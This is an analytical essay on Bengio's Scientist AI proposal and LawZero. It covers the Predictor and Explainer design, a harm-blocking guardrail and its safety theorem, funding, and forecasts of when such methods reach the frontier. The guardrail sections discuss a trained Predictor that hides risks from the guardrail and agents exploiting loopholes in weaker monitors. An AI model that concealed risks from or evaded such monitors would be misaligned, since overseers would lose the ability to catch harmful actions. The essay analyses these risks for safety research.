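Drawing more samples can find another peak if the sampler proposes it often enough. Suppose an explanation should have 50 percent of the probability, but the sampler proposes it only once in 10,000 attempts. A hundred samples have about a 1 percent chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 samples. Once the explanation has been sampled, importance sampling could correct its weight. Extra samples are therefore a good way to fix moderate errors, but finding explanations that the sampler almost never proposes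 takes a lot of computation.

Developers can also use the computation for better exploration during training. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) calls GFlowNets "notoriously difficult to train" and estimates that several recent exploration methods take up to four times as long per sample. That slowdown would be acceptable if the methods reliably found everything important. However, *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) was still investigating whether a small loss guarantees an accurate distribution.

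### From mathematics problems to open-ended questions

The largest successful application of GFlowNets seems to be GFlowRL, which was used to train the 235-billion-weight Qwen3 model five years after the first GFlowNet paper. Progress was much faster than it was for weight posteriors, and it came from adapting the method to software and hardware that developers already used for reinforcement learning. However, the largest experiments described here that sample an actual Bayesian posterior over reasoning are still the 2023 ones with the 6-billion-weight GPT-J.

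Mathematics is also an unusually easy test. GFlowRL learned from about 17,000 problems whose final answers a program could check. For a question such as why a bank failed or whether a minister lied, the score would have to come from a learned prior and likelihood. If either were wrong, even a perfect sampler would give wrong probabilities.

Missing an explanation also matters more when Scientist AI is judging whether an action is safe than when a model needs only one correct proof to answer a question. The explanation its sampler misses may be the one in which the action does harm.

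## Scientist AI from the 2025 proposal to the 2026 predictor

The GFlowNet experiments tested only part of what Scientist AI would have to do. The 2025 proposal from Bengio's group describes the whole system in words. The group's 2026 paper covers one component, the Predictor, in mathematical detail, but leaves important parts of the training method unfinished.

### The 2025 design

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. Suppose people in a town fall ill, and the world model gives a 70 percent probability to a chemical leak in the water and 30 percent to bacteria. If boiling the water has a 5 percent chance of making it safe when the cause is the chemical and a 95 percent chance when it is bacteria, the inference machine should put the overall chance that boiling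 works at 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 32 percent.

The proposal lists three uses: helping scientists with research, checking AI agents' planned actions before they act, and helping researchers build more advanced AI safely. The training objective was to have a single best solution, so that more computing power would bring the system closer to the right probabilities.

A forecast can also change the event it describes, as when voters abandon a candidate whom a trusted system predicts will lose. The 2025 proposal avoided this by making predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. The 2026 version predicts what would happen if it released a particular forecast. Suppose that publishing a probability q of victory makes the candidate's real chance 0.3 + 0.5q. A published forecast of 40 percent would be wrong, because the real chance would become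 50 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent would be right, because the real chance would also be 60 percent. Some questions have several forecasts that would be right once published, or none, and separate code that people can inspect then selects what to release.

The 2026 version also divides the work differently. A generative model called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might help the Predictor answer a question. The theories remain in the mathematics, but no component has to list them.

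### Claims, facts and hidden statements

Bengio and colleagues would first convert all the training text into two kinds of records, to separate what people write from what is true. A communication act records that someone said something, with details such as the source and date. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Most text would become communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the society said so in 2025.

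The factual form is also used to name hidden statements that no record confirms. When someone claims X, the Explainer has to include "X is true" among the statements that might explain the claim. It can add others, such as "the speaker profits if people believe X".

Suppose a company announces that its new drug works. Before the announcement, the Predictor gives the drug a 20 percent chance of working. It expects such an announcement with probability 95 percent if the drug works and 60 percent if it doesn't. The total probability of the announcement is

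0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67

and the probability that the drug works, given the announcement, is 0.19/0.67, or 28 percent. The Predictor can therefore learn from the announcement without believing it.

During training, the announcement is a known fact, so the Predictor improves its fit by raising the 0.67. It could do this by changing any of the three estimates behind that number, and the announcement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Identifying the wrong estimate requires other records, such as trial results and the later fate of other drugs that companies praised.

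The Predictor can answer a question in one pass. For a more careful answer, the Explainer proposes several sets of hidden statements, and the Predictor judges them and averages the results. Users could read the statements as an explanation of the answer. This takes more computation than the single pass that makes amortized inference attractive.

Converting the text is a large task. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion must achieve but does not provide a finished algorithm. When it is unclear whether something is a fact or a claim, the conversion should treat it as a claim.

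### A loss with the Bayesian answer as its minimum

Let Pₙ be the exact Bayesian posterior after n records, and let Q stand for the Predictor's answers to all possible questions. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J with

J(Pₙ) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

so the only way to reach the lowest possible loss is to give the Bayesian answer to every question. This is a list of properties that J must have, and the paper does not turn it into a complete formula.

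The loss could include a penalty for contradictions, since the paper describes training as removing inconsistencies. For the drug, the Predictor's probabilities imply a 0.2 × 0.95 = 19 percent chance that the drug works and the company announces it. If the Predictor's direct estimate for that combination were 30 percent, the penalty could be the squared logarithm of the ratio, (log(0.30/0.19))², or about 0.21.

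J has to reward both consistency and fit to the records, and combine them with the prior over causal models. A network could have perfectly consistent beliefs while ignoring the evidence. Rewarding fit alone would not work either, because every record is a true statement, so a network that called everything true, including the records' negations, would fit them all.

For this objective to produce accurate answers, the prior must include a correct causal model of the world, and the data must reveal more about that model as they accumulate. Facts about the world must explain what people say better than a catalog of other people's statements would. This is plausible, because one fact about a drug can explain thousands of statements by doctors, patients and regulators. The network must also interpret the hidden statements as people intend them.

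The assumption that matters most for the timeline is that, with enough training, the Predictor's answers get close to the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask. Bengio and colleagues use it to prove that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the exact posterior is not. The proof is a few lines long because the assumption already includes most of the conclusion. Researchers on approximate inference have been trying for thirty years to find out whether a network can get close to a complicated posterior.

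### The guardrail and the safety theorem

The Predictor's first job would be as a guardrail that blocks dangerous outputs. The guardrail compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it gives no answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which rise by about 1.1 whether the probability of harm goes from 1 to 3 percent or from 0.01 to 0.03 percent. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold that people choose.

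Small increases can add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that developers would have to check the whole sequence of answers as well as each one.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that hides risks from the guardrail. To avoid encouraging this, training may reward the Predictor only for explaining its fixed dataset, and never for what happens after someone uses its answers. The theorem then limits the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor:

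P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When the possible networks are grouped by their loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must make 10,000 separate mistakes to cause widespread harm. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and the mistakes were independent, the combined probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a network's mistakes often have a common cause. If a single false belief about depression produced all 10,000, the combined probability would still be 1 percent. The paper says that the 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence,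 but the theorem therefore does not establish a probability that small.

Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so nobody can estimate R by creating many of them and counting the dangerous ones. The proposed alternative is to search for dangerous Predictors with SGLD, a method for sampling network weights. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Scientist AI may therefore need some of the older Bayesian methods to test its safety, even though it doesn't need them to answer questions.

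### Bengio's case for a short path

In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that building Scientist AI was "not something that's going to take a decade", because the design is close to that of current AI and can reuse its tools.

He described the goal as approximating a posterior over questions in natural language. The Predictor's own weights are still a point estimate under this approach, so slow progress on weight posteriors is a poor reason to expect the same delay for the Predictor.

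Developers could also keep the transformer architecture, or replace it with whatever works best, and train the network by ordinary gradient descent on the same raw text. Bengio compared the new objective to maximum likelihood, which developers already use for pretraining. Better methods for memory or for learning from new data would carry over too. TabPFN is a good precedent for this part of the argument, because it is a fairly standard transformer that makes approximate Bayesian predictions as a result of what it was trained on.

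Bengio did not expect training Scientist AI to take a significantly different amount of computation from ordinary training. That is less certain, because the Explainer has to write hidden statements during training. Suppose a claim is 30 tokens long and the Explainer writes four explanations of 50 tokens each. The system then processes 230 tokens instead of 30, nearly eight times as many. Developers could reduce this by having the Explainer write explanations for only some claims, but the system would then get less training on hidden facts. Papamarkou and colleagues wanted Bayesian methods to take no more computation than a point estimate, and Scientist AI could miss that target even without a weight posterior.

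Bengio also expected Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power, because it would have to reason in steps that the Predictor can check and because knowledge of causes should help it in unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was skeptical, since companies would presumably invest more in an approach that gave them better models. Bengio replied that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that they did not really understand his work, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so that last reason no longer applies.

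Bengio's forecast has a rough deadline of April 2036, which makes it better in one respect than most forecasts by advocates of Bayesian deep learning. But he didn't say what has to exist by then. A small prototype, a guardrail that companies use and a full-scale competitor to the leading models could arrive many years apart.

### Learning hidden facts without an answer key

Wiblin's main technical doubt was whether a system that learns the factual form from mathematics and the hard sciences could use it for psychology or politics, where it would have very few verified facts to learn from. He could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart".

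For example, three witnesses might answer many yes-or-no questions for which the truth is "yes" half the time. One model could assume that each witness is independently right 90 percent of the time, and another that each is independently right only 10 percent. Both models predict the same pattern of answers, because swapping true and false everywhere turns one into the other. A network trained only on the answers could therefore fit them perfectly and still have every hidden fact backwards.

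A single verified fact can be enough to choose between the models. If the truth is "yes" and all three witnesses said so, the probability of their answers is 0.729 under the first model and 0.001 under the second. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training could not work without at least some verified facts. He wants them mainly to teach the network what the factual form means, so that people can use that form to ask questions whose answers nobody knows.

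Bengio and colleagues give a further reason to expect this to carry over. The same words appear in factual records, claims, translations and contradictions across many subjects. A network that reversed the meaning of "true" only for politics would need a more complicated model of the world, and the prior gives simpler models more weight. This argument is reasonable against a complete reversal but weaker against ordinary errors, such as slightly overestimating a profession's honesty, because those add little or no complexity. Most politicians' private intentions never become public, so such an error could go uncorrected for a long time.

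This problem is related to eliciting latent knowledge, the AI safety problem of getting a system to report what it actually believes when there are no correct labels for those beliefs. The paper says its design only partly solves this. A network might still have beliefs that it can't express as statements.

The three targets of Bayesian inference differ most in how well their answers can be checked. Researchers can test a weight posterior's predictions on held-out data, and simulators supply known answers. For Scientist AI, developers can check predictions about computer programs by running as many new programs as they like, and they can check forecasts of public events once the events have happened. But they have neither a simulator nor a later answer for hidden statements about motives or about harms that have never occurred.

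Bengio thinks that the system would fail safely in such areas by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1. An exact Bayesian with a sensible prior should do this, but a trained network might not. For example, image classifiers can remain confident about badly damaged photographs.

### How close training gets to the minimum

J has the right minimum, but training may not reach it. GFlowNets also have the exact posterior as their ideal solution, yet they can miss whole explanations.

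A Predictor can also have a low average loss while making large errors on rare questions. Suppose one training question in 1,000 concerns serious harm, and the Predictor's probability is off by 50 percentage points on each of those but exactly right on the rest. If the loss were the average squared error, it would be 0.00025. A Predictor that was off by about 1.6 points on every question would have the same loss but be a much better guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give the safety questions substantial weight. This should help with known kinds of harm, though developers still have to think of the right questions.

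Requiring the Explainer to consider whether each claim is true gives some protection against missing explanations. If even one engineer has said that a dam is unsafe, the Explainer must include the possibility that the engineer is right when it explains that statement. But there may be no claims about a new kind of action, and then the Explainer has to identify the danger without one.

Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is intractable, and say their claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. They leave measuring a real Predictor's distance from that limit to future work. Until then, they recommend keeping wide safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation may be poor. Bengio also wants the network to estimate how far off each of its probabilities might be. This would be useful, but the estimate would come from the same network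 and could fail on the same questions.

Researchers have measured this kind of error on some problems for weight posteriors and simulators, but no comparable measurement exists for a posterior over everything people can say about the world.

### Whether a guardrail could arrive in time

Wiblin also raised the objection that companies might find the idea "nice in theory" but have no time for it. They were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on ordinary AI, which would keep improving while LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, did its research.

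Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his plan should yield something useful whenever time runs out. The first product would be a guardrail added to companies' existing monitoring systems, possibly an imperfect version that does not meet all the theorem's conditions. The second would be an agent built on the same Predictor, with similar guarantees. He hoped to speed up the engineering over the following year or two, but conceded that it might not be fast enough and argued that the stakes justify trying anyway.

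Companies can adopt a guardrail more easily than a new kind of model because they can keep their existing agents. The cost of a guardrail is harder to predict. Wiblin estimated that one as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill. Bengio agreed, but said a guardrail might need less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. He also warned in the same interview that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. A guardrail that uses less computing power than the agent may therefore be adequate for today's agents but too weak for later ones.

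Bengio said the later agent, however, would probably need about as large a network and as much computing power as the best models of its time, which his organization could not afford on its own.

### Planned experiments, funding and results

LawZero planned to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare each with an existing open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to fine-tune a larger pretrained model with the new objective, measuring honesty and ability along the way. Fine-tuning should produce a more capable system for much less money, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to training from scratch. Bengio and colleagues say that the real Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, although fine-tuning experiments could provide evidence for the approach.

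The small models are affordable to train. Training 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. A GPU that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 33,000 hours, which costs around $100,000 at $3 an hour. Even if the Explainer made training eight times as expensive, one run would cost less than $1 million. Cost probably didn't prevent a first small test, though developing the method would take many runs and a lot of engineering.

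LawZero started with US$30 million, and The Logic reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation. Bengio gave about the same figure in April 2026 and expected to have hundreds of millions soon. Talks with governments were already under way. In February, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) had listed LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale.

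The largest commitment came on September 16, when LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The sum is several times what LawZero had raised before and probably enough for the planned experiments, but well short of the billions of dollars that Bengio thinks a full-scale model trained from scratch would need. He hopes successful small models will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to fund one.

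The main results public by December 2026 are mathematical and come from the July paper, which formally describes the Predictor, gives conditions under which it would be accurate, and proves the theorem about dangerous Predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, describes proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions. It also says the safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor.

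Bengio did mention one early experimental finding in April. Most of the open-weight models his team tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. This complicates the second kind of experiment. If a model's score fell from 80 to 75 percent after training with the Scientist AI objective, the objective might have made the model less capable, or the model might only have lost its advantage on that benchmark. Fine-tuning a second copy on ordinary text for the same length of time would help separate the two effects.

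## How long other machine learning alternatives took to reach the frontier

Nobody has published results from a trained Predictor, so there is no public track record from which to estimate how soon it might compete with ordinary AI. Reference-class forecasting instead bases the estimate on how similar projects turned out. For a machine learning method, three dates are useful: when a first version worked, when the method first won a competition, and when leading systems began to use it. Niche uses don't count toward the third date. For example, neural networks were reading handwritten bank checks in the 1990s, long before they became central to AI.

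### Twelve methods

Some methods replaced only one component of the existing recipe. A 2017 Google paper introduced the transformer and reported record translation scores, and OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT used it in 2018. In 2024, the optimizer Muon set a speed record for training a small GPT-2, and in 2025 Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with a version of it.

A mixture of experts, which splits part of a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each input, took much longer to reach the frontier. Robert Jacobs and colleagues introduced the idea in 1991. IBM's Watson used a variant to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, according to Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. Noam Shazeer and colleagues adapted it to large language networks in 2017, and Google announced in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 used it. Capsule networks, which represent an object's position and angle with groups of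 units, have not reached the frontier. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton showed that a capsule network could separate overlapping handwritten digits better than an ordinary network, but capsule networks never led on a major benchmark.

Other methods changed the training objective. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI used them to beat the previous best image generators in 2021, and OpenAI released the diffusion-based DALL·E 2 in 2022. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots from human preferences in 2017. By 2020, people preferred summaries from an OpenAI model trained this way to human-written ones, and OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022. Bayesian neural networks also had an early success, when MacKay used them to win a 1993 contest to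 predict a building's energy use, but the developers of leading systems never adopted them.

The most ambitious methods replaced nearly everything, including the hardware or the way people write models. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network trained on two GPUs, won the ImageNet contest, and Google put a deep network into Android's speech recognition. Spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do, run best on specialized chips. Sander Bohte and colleagues published a way to train them in 2000. Noah Goodman and colleagues introduced Church, an early general-purpose probabilistic programming language, in 2008.

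| Method | What it replaced | First working version | First contested win | Leading systems | Delay in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muon | Component | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 | 1 |
| Transformer | Component | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 1 |
| State-space models and their relatives | Component | 2021 | 2021 | 2026 | 5 |
| Mixture of experts | Component | 1991 | 2011 | 2024 | 33 |
| Capsule networks | Component | 2017 | – | – | Over 9 |
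| Training from human feedback | Objective | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 5 |
| Diffusion models | Objective | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 7 |
| GFlowNets | Objective | 2021 | 2025 | – | Over 5 |
| Bayesian network weights | Objective | 1992 | 1993 | – | Over 34 |
| Deep networks with backpropagation | Whole stack | 1986 | 2012 | 2012 | 26 |
| Spiking networks | Whole stack | 2000 | – | – | Over 26 |
| Probabilistic programming | Whole stack | 2008 | – | – | Over 18 |

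Among the methods that reached the frontier, the median delay was 3 years for those that changed a component, 6 years for those that changed the objective and 26 years for those that changed the whole stack. This fits the idea that smaller changes reach the frontier sooner, but only one method in the last group got there. Small changes can also fail, as capsules did, or take decades.

The delays depend heavily on the starting date. The mixture of experts took 7 years instead of 33 if we count from 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues put it into a large language network. The delay for backpropagation would be 49 years if we used Hooker's date of 1963 for the first paper on it. People can therefore argue for either a short or a long Scientist AI timeline by choosing different starting dates.

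### State-space models arrived as part of a hybrid

A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long texts slow it down just as large tables slow down TabPFN. A state-space model instead updates a fixed-size memory, called its state. In a simple version, the model halves its state before adding each new input, so the inputs 8, 4 and 2 give states of 8, 8 and 6. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the model can no longer look up an individual input.

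Albert Gu and colleagues' S4 took the lead on a benchmark of long sequences in 2021. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, lets each input control what the model keeps in memory. Large hybrids of Mamba layers and attention followed. *CLASP* (2026) describes them as matching or surpassing pure transformers on standard benchmarks with much less computation, although earlier hybrids did worse at deep reasoning.

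*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven of the best open-weight models as of September 2026. Five of them, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model, mixed attention with layers that keep a running memory. These layers were Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, not Mamba itself, and Tan and colleagues put both in the neighboring family of linear attention. The table still counts this as Mamba reaching the frontier, because Gated DeltaNet's developers presented it as an improvement on Mamba's second version. Under a stricter definition, Mamba would not have reached the frontier yet.

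All eleven models also kept a way to look up earlier tokens directly, so the newer layers have reduced the use of attention without replacing it. Developers sometimes go back to full attention. MiniMax did so after building a hybrid with linear attention, and then moved to a mixture of full and sparse attention. Other developers are still adopting hybrids. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes a family of small research models, released in November 2026, in which 80 percent of the layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20 percent are full attention.

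### The forecast depends on the class

Suppose k out of n similar methods have succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one succeeds at

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the Bayesian forecast from a uniform prior, which gave 4/5 after three heads in three tosses. It treats each method as another toss of the same coin, so the forecast depends heavily on which methods count as similar.

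Scientist AI would change the training objective but keep existing networks and chips, if Bengio is right that current tools carry over. Two of the four new objectives in the table reached leading systems, so the rule gives 3/6, or 50 percent. But Scientist AI is also a Bayesian method that would rely on approximate inference. None of the three such methods in the table (Bayesian weights, GFlowNets and probabilistic programming) reached leading systems, which gives 1/5, or 20 percent. Adding TabPFN, which led on small tabular datasets about three years after its first paper, would raise that to 2/6, or 33 percent.

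Edge suggests a third class. It lists six famous successes, such as Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the age of the main algorithm behind each, which ranges from 10 to 25 years. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides a fourth class. It retests 19 proposed improvements to the transformer, each of which had looked good in at least one published evaluation.

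| Class | Successes | Laplace's rule | Median delay of the successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge's famous breakthroughs | 6 of 6 | 88% | 18.5 years |
| New training objectives | 2 of 4 | 50% | 6 years |
| Bayesian methods, without TabPFN | 0 of 3 | 20% | – |
| Transformer modifications | 1 of 19 | 10% | Not measured |

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion weights for each modification, using the same data and settings. They repeated the baseline three times to measure how much scores varied by chance. Six modifications seemed to help, but only two still did after a correction for the number tested. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, Softpick, raised average accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points at the smaller size. The researchers didn't tune the settings for each modification, so some that failed might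 have worked with tuning. But *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) had also found that many modifications didn't help.

The transformer modifications are the best-documented class, but they are probably too pessimistic a comparison. A developer has little reason to pursue a gain of half a percentage point, whereas Scientist AI offers something ordinary training isn't meant to provide. The new objectives seem to be the closest match, but there are only four of them, which is a serious drawback.

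### Remembered winners and unfinished cases

Edge's success rate of 100 percent can't be used to estimate a new method's chances, because the list includes only methods already known to be breakthroughs. Suppose researchers propose 100 methods in a year and 10 eventually succeed. A historian who remembers only the successes would count 10 out of 10, and Laplace's rule would put the next method's chance of success at 92 percent. If the historian counted all 100 methods, the rule would give 11 percent. The table of twelve methods has a milder form of this bias, since it includes well-known disappointments but not methods that hardly anyone remembers.

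Edge's median delay may still be informative, because it describes how long the successes took. Edge argues that a lack of data held back the algorithms, which were on average about 18 years old at the time of the breakthrough, while the main datasets were less than 3 years old. If that's right, the date to watch for Scientist AI is when developers finish a large collection of text sorted into claims and verified facts. But the last ingredient to arrive will always have the shortest delay, and Edge doesn't date the hardware that each breakthrough used.

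Counting unfinished cases as failures causes the opposite error. GFlowNets are five years old, and diffusion models hadn't reached leading systems at that age either. A fairer approach is to choose a deadline and include only methods that have had that long. Training from human feedback and diffusion models both reached leading systems within seven years of a first working version, but Bayesian weights did not. GFlowNets haven't had seven years yet, so we exclude them. That leaves two successes out of three, and Laplace's rule then gives the next method a 60 percent chance of success within seven years.

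Leaving out unfinished cases when calculating delays makes recent methods look too fast. A method from 2021 that has already reached the frontier can't have taken more than five years, and slower methods from the same year don't have a delay to record yet. This may partly explain why the newest methods in the table have the shortest delays. For Scientist AI, the seven years have not started, because no one has publicly shown a working version.

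### A method that starts behind

While a new method matures, ordinary AI keeps improving, partly because developers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and fitted the relation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training computation and b represents the quality of its algorithms. They estimated k as 0.168 and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

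A method limited to algorithms from two years ago would then need 6 × 6 = 36 times as much computation to match ordinary AI. If a competitive training run cost $1 billion with current algorithms, the same result would cost $36 billion with the older ones.

The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Llama models, which gave yearly gains of 1 to 50 times. Their central estimate was 9 when they considered only the models with the best algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2, based on how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score on science questions fell for open-weight models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a level another model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

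| Estimate | Yearly gain | Handicap after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 36 times |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 81 times |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 256 to 3,600 times |

Few new methods would lose all of these gains. If a method inherits a share s of them, measured on a logarithmic scale, its handicap after t years is

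6^(t(1 − s))

With s = 3/4 and t = 2, the handicap falls from 36 to about 2.4. If the Explainer also made training eight times as expensive, as in the earlier example, Scientist AI would need about 20 times as much computation in total. With full inheritance, only the factor of eight would remain.

### Which gains Scientist AI could inherit

Published designs spread quickly. Moonshot AI described Kimi Delta Attention in 2025, and by August 2026 a competitor was using it in GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models that Tan and colleagues compared. If Scientist AI can use any network that ordinary AI uses, it should benefit from such improvements, which can be large. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer alone was worth nearly two years of progress, so a method that couldn't use transformers would start roughly that far behind.

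LawZero may find it harder to use improvements in reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities had improved roughly twice as fast after April 2024, and that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers train such models partly by rewarding them for correct answers. Scientist AI's safety argument requires that the model be rewarded only for explaining a fixed dataset, so LawZero might have to redesign these methods or do without them.

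Trade secrets are another limit. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period it studied, much less than Ho and colleagues' rate implies for even two years. But developers differed by up to 61 times in the computation they needed to reach the same capability. If so, a newcomer's main problems would be its competitors' private knowledge and the size of their computing budgets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training computation of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a two-year-old computing budget would have 1/25 as much computation. If its algorithms were also two years old, the combined gap would be 25 × 36 = 900 times.

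LawZero's planned comparisons at under 10 billion weights could show whether its method is at a disadvantage at that size, but not necessarily how large the disadvantage would be at full scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested whether the biggest historical gains depend on scale. According to a summary in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grows as models get larger. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption. Scientist AI could therefore look competitive in a small model and fall behind in a large one, or the reverse.

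Small-scale comparisons can also mislead if they use the wrong measure. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one modification had a training-style loss only 2.4 percent worse than the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on benchmarks.

### If AI speeds up the research

AI systems now do part of the work of developing new AI, which could shorten the delays for alternatives too. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026; reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

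Suppose an alternative needs two years of research at the old speed, inherits nothing, and faces competitors who improve sixfold a year. A competitor that doubled its research speed would improve 36-fold a year.

| Who works twice as fast | Time until the alternative works | Its handicap at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2 years | 36 times |
| Both sides | 1 year | 36 times |
| Only the alternative's developers | 1 year | 6 times |
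| Only the leading companies | 2 years | 1,296 times |

If both sides speed up equally, the alternative arrives sooner but is still just as far behind. This should shorten a forecast in calendar years without changing a forecast of whether the method will be competitive. LawZero can use the same public models as everyone else, but leading companies also have unreleased models and far more computing power for experiments, so the case in the last row is a real risk.

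Faster coding may speed up either side less than it seems. One example, from the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, is a team that spends half its time on work other than coding. If every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can at most double the team's output. For Scientist AI, the slow part might be converting text into claims and facts, which AI could help with, or checking whether its probabilities about unfamiliar harms are right, which might have to wait for events.

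A deliberate slowdown by the leading companies would help an alternative more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Scientist AI would then have a fixed target for a while, and a guardrail based on Scientist AI might help companies meet the condition for crossing the limit. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, so ordinary AI could keep improving under a limit based on loss alone.
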